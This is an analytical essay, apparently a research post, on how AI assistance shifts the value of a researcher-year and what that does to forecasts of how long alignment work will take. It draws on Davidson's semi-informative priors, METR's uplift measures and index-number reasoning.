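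When productivity doubles annually, 63% of the work happens in the final year. Halfway through the period, the field has done only a fifth of the work. A reviewer who extrapolates in a straight line from that point would expect the whole task to take about five times as long as the time already spent, when it will take only twice as long.

Fast drift also makes the forecast date depend less on the difficulty estimate. If alignment needed 100,000 researcher-years instead of 10,000, a field of constant size would need 145 more years. A field growing at 21% a year would need about 11 more, and one whose productivity also doubled annually would need only two and a half more. Two people who agreed on the difficulty could still forecast dates more than a decade apart because they expected different drift.

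A single doubling is the highest median for value in the METR survey, and is probably an overestimate. A doubling every year is a much stronger assumption. The unit could also drift downwards. If a researcher-year lost 5% of its value each year, about as fast as research productivity fell in Bloom and colleagues' crop data, the 7.4 years would become 8.5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research gets harder, but suggests that automation could raise output by far more than the growing difficulty lowers it. It also notes that developers can add computing power much faster than universities can train researchers, so the growth rate could jump too. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect for alignment.

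### What happens to a spread of probabilities

Many people would hesitate to commit to a single number like 10,000. Suppose someone thinks alignment needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and spreads her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. She then gives a third to each of three ranges: 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and 100,000 to 1,000,000. For any amount of effort E within the whole range, her probability that it will be enough is

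log₁₀(E / 1,000) / 3.

If she expects the field to supply 10,000 researcher-years by some date, she gives alignment a one-third chance of being solved by then. If each of those years is worth ten of the ones she had in mind, the field supplies the equivalent of 100,000 and the chance rises to two thirds. If each is worth a tenth, the chance falls to zero. A tenfold error in the unit shifts her probability by about 33 percentage points in either direction, and a twofold error shifts it by about 10.

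Her great uncertainty partly protects her from the tenfold error. Someone sure that the answer lay between 10,000 and 100,000 would go from predicting certain failure to predicting certain success because of the same error.

Errors of this size are realistic once AI does much of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many researchers OpenAI's computing power could replace if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Treating that as a researcher's daily output suggests a workforce of 20 million. But a researcher's day might correspond to anything from 50,000 to five million tokens, so the estimate runs from 2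 million to 200 million. A hundredfold error like this would move two thirds of the probability in the example.

The upper end of the spread is also a choice. If it were ten million instead of one million, the chance that 10,000 researcher-years are enough would fall from a third to a quarter, without any new evidence about alignment.

### Measuring effort in percentages

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) without needing an upper limit. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely AGI would seem by 2036 to someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2020, but knew nothing about what AI systems could do.

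He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. Counting each year from 1956 as one attempt, or trial, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore chooses the chance of success on the first trial himself, using the records of other ambitious technologies. His central value is 1/300 for a calendar year. In the simplest version, the chance falls to 1/(300 + n) after n failures, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses a little background knowledge and leaves out most of the evidence. Another input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures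 lower the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a hundred failures lower a chance of 1/100 to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

Calendar years ignore how many people are working. Davidson's alternative is to count each 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. This follows from the growth economists' formula for research, with λ at 1 and φ below 1. Adding up progress over time gives

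A = k·R^(1/(1 − φ)),

where A is the level of the technology, R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. A 1% rise in R then always raises A by the same percentage. With φ at 0.5, for example, it raises A by 2.01%. If each 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI, so is each 1% rise in R.

A field that grows at a constant rate goes through the same number of these trials every year. At 4.3% growth, which Davidson treats as typical of research, there are about four a year. Based on the number of published papers, he took AI research to be growing at 11%, which gives ten or eleven trials a year. AI therefore went through about two and a half times as many trials as a typical field, and the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%.

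He also tried counting each 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These figures are too old to use as forecasts, and even at the time Davidson meant them only as a starting point. The method is more useful here than the results, because it could also describe uncertainty about alignment.

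When effort is measured in doublings, a constant miscount cancels out, as it did in the estimates of remaining years based on McAleese's count. Suppose the technical field has done 3,400 researcher-years and will do another 10,000. The total rises to 13,400, which is almost exactly two doublings. If the count missed half the researchers, correcting it would double both totals, but the number of doublings would stay the same.

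Drift in the unit doesn't cancel out. If the starting count of 3,400 researcher-years is right but each of the next 10,000 is worth double, the total rises to 23,400, or 2.8 doublings. A miscount that varies over time causes the same problem. McAleese's data give a starting count of 1,900 researcher-years under straight-line growth, and adding 10,000 to that makes 2.6 doublings.

The formula already accounts for some drift. If research gets harder only because the field has used up its easy ideas, φ captures that, and equal percentage increases in effort still bring equal percentage gains. φ doesn't capture AI assistance, because that comes mostly from outside alignment.

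Davidson considered using a single researcher-year as the trial, which is closer to how people usually state alignment's difficulty, but thought the results unreasonable. With that trial, if the field grows exponentially, most of the probability falls in a short period, such as the years around the fiftieth. Even after a thousand years of failure, the forecast chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever.

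### Is the choice of trial arbitrary?

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how one divides time into trials. It puts the chance of AGI in AI's first ten years at 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Since no trial length is obviously right, a critic can say the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a modified rule to deal with this.

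Davidson replies that the problem disappears if one chooses the first-trial probability and the definition of a trial together. Someone might first decide that AI had a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. Using one-month trials instead of one-year trials would then mean twelve times as many attempts, each with a much smaller chance of success, and the forecast would hardly change.

This is a good answer about years and months, but it doesn't settle whether to count years, researchers or chips. Davidson's central estimate nearly quadruples when he counts compute instead of calendar years. So he gives each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for how strongly each had predicted AGI by 2020. He says he set the starting weights by intuition. The choice of unit is still subjective, but readers can see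 how much the estimate depends on it and use their own weights.

### Why one conversion factor can't fit every problem

AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others, so no single number can correct for drift in the researcher-year. The right correction depends on which tasks a problem requires. If coding became ten times faster and nothing else changed, the estimate for a problem that is mostly coding would need a much larger correction than the estimate for a problem that involves little coding.

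| Problem | Share of work that is coding | Researcher-years before AI | Researcher-years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly experiments | 80% | 12,000 | 3,360 |
| Mostly theory | 20% | 8,000 | 6,560 |

A researcher-year produces 3.6 times as much progress as before on the experimental problem and 1.2 times as much on the theoretical one. The experimental problem was harder than the theoretical one before AI but is easier afterwards. Which problem is harder in researcher-years therefore depends on which year's researchers are meant.

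Economists call this an index-number problem. When bread gets cheaper and rent doesn't, the change in the cost of living depends on how much a household spends on each. The household may buy more bread because it is cheaper, so the inflation rate calculated from last year's purchases can differ from the one calculated from this year's.

METR applies the same reasoning to AI assistance and distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI would make someone at the mix of work she did before she had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes her at the mix she does now. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the useful work she gets done. Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two.

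The three can be far apart even for one researcher with one tool. Suppose she spent half her time coding before AI, coding becomes ten times faster, and the elasticity between coding and her other work is 1, so she still spends half her time on each. Her old mix of work would now take 55% of the time it used to, an uplift of 1.8. Her new mix contains ten times as much code, and a year of it would have taken 5.5 years without AI, an uplift of 5.5. Her uplift in value is the square root of ten, or 3.2.

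All three answers come from the same fact about her week. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks whether to measure the share of time someone spends on a task before or after she starts using AI. In this example, the choice changes the estimated gain from 1.8 to 5.5 when the researcher assumes her mix of work is fixed.

The gap is widest for what *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls "Cadillac tasks", where uplift on new tasks is much greater than uplift in value. An alignment researcher might have an agent test 500 minor variations of a method because it takes little effort. Testing them all by hand could have taken her a year, but without the agent she would have tested ten and learned nearly as much. Crediting the agent with a researcher-year would greatly exaggerate its contribution. Anthropic warns similarly about counting tasks. If a developer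 uses Claude for ten changes to a program, nine may be minor documentation edits and only one important.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, which summarizes the METR work, treats uplift in value as the measure that matters for policy and says that existing estimates typically measure something else. That seems right for estimating AI's effect on the economy. For a difficulty estimate that assumes a fixed body of work, uplift on old tasks gives the right conversion if "old tasks" means the work the problem needs rather than what researchers happened to be doing.

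### Five repairs

One repair is to fix the reference researcher at a base year such as 2023, as with the quality weights. The difficulty estimate then keeps its meaning, and all the drift goes into q. But simply counting people no longer works, because someone has to convert each later piece of work into 2023 terms.

People are not good at estimating how long an AI system's work would take by hand. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes an AI system that analyses health data and writes a paper about it in six to eight and a half hours. Reviewers gave 34 estimates of how long the same project would take by hand, ranging from 5 to 90 person-days, or 0.02 to 0.36 researcher-years at 250 working days a year. 15% of respondents thought such work would never be publishable without human involvement. If they are right, the system's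 work replaces less than a whole project.

Estimates from people who have done the work themselves are not necessarily better. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the effort of reproducing computing experiments roughly four- to sixfold. But the researchers estimated the manual effort from memory of similar work, and they warn that the figure isn't a measured speed-up. Even perfect memories wouldn't solve the index-number problem, because converting effort into base-year researcher time would still require a different rate for each kind of work.

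The field could instead report people, compute and AI labour separately, in full-time researchers, chip-hours for experiments, and agent-hours or tokens. This needs no exchange rates, and readers who later find a good rate can apply it to the old figures. But three separate numbers don't give a date for finishing the work, and they can't show whether a field with more chips and fewer people is doing more work than another. AI companies would also have to publish figures on safety compute that they now mostly keep private.

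Anyone who wants a forecast has to combine the three again. Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% rise in a mixture of labour and compute, L^α·C^(1−α), but leaves open how to estimate its chance of success. In his existing model, he chose to treat five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years, based on how fast better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for one image-recognition benchmark. With cautious assumptions about spending, using one instead of five raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13%. Reporting the three separately would at least keep this judgment out of the basic data.

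Davidson prefers to express researcher-years as percentage growth in total effort. This is the best protection against a consistently incomplete list of researchers, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the problem, so a funder can't tell from "three more doublings" how many people to hire. Three more doublings means 23,800 further researcher-years if the field has done 3,400, but 70,000 if it has done Dearnaley's figure of 10,000.

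It also makes the forecast depend heavily on the value of past work. Suppose nine tenths of the first 3,400 researcher-years were wasted. If future work is equally wasteful, the waste cancels out and the next 10,000 still amount to two doublings. If researchers have now found the right approach and waste nothing, the same 10,000 amount to almost five. People who think alignment has barely started can therefore expect either slow or very fast progress, depending on whether they think the field has learned from its mistakes.

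Stating difficulty as research milestones avoids counting effort. A milestone could be a method that lets weak supervisors train a production model to 90% of the performance it would achieve with correct labels, or a test for hidden goals that works on models it wasn't designed for. A milestone keeps its meaning even if AI does all the work, and people can check whether the field has reached it. But researchers who disagree about what alignment requires will write different lists of milestones. Those who think alignment needs a new basic concept may be unable to write a list, because they would have to know roughly what the concept was.

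A list also doesn't show how long each item will take, and time estimates are very sensitive to how the items are related. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 if several independent goals remained, each of which researchers had pursued since 1956 without success. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the chance was 20% for one remaining goal and 0.8% for three. The result is the same if researchers have already achieved 997 other goals, because the calculation assumes that success on one goal doesn't change the chance of success on the others. Alignment milestones would probably be related, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean a distant date.

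The remaining option is to state difficulty as serial time, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. This corrects a fault Davidson acknowledges in his own measure, which counts a doubling of total effort the same whether it takes one year or ten. It can also remove much of the disagreement about drift. If the illustrative problem had an eight-year chain, the estimates of 3.1, 4.9 and 7.4 years would all become eight, while those of 9.8 and 16.1 would not change.

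Biomedical research has examples of such steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that a clinical trial would still take years even if an AI agent designed the perfect drug in seconds. In an expert survey for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), one respondent wrote that AI might speed up data analysis but couldn't change how long peer review takes or how quickly co-authors reply. Another described a project that spent 12 months on experiments that optimized the wrong thing, and doubted that human-level AI would have prevented it.

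Large training runs take time, and finding out how a deployed model behaves over a year takes a year. But most of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order may be thinking, and nobody knows how long that part is. Serial time also doesn't show how much difference more researchers would make, which is what people usually want from an effort estimate. It can drift too, because an agent that runs an experiment overnight and has planned the next one by morning shortens every step in which people used to do the planning and coding. An estimate of serial time therefore needs a base year as well.
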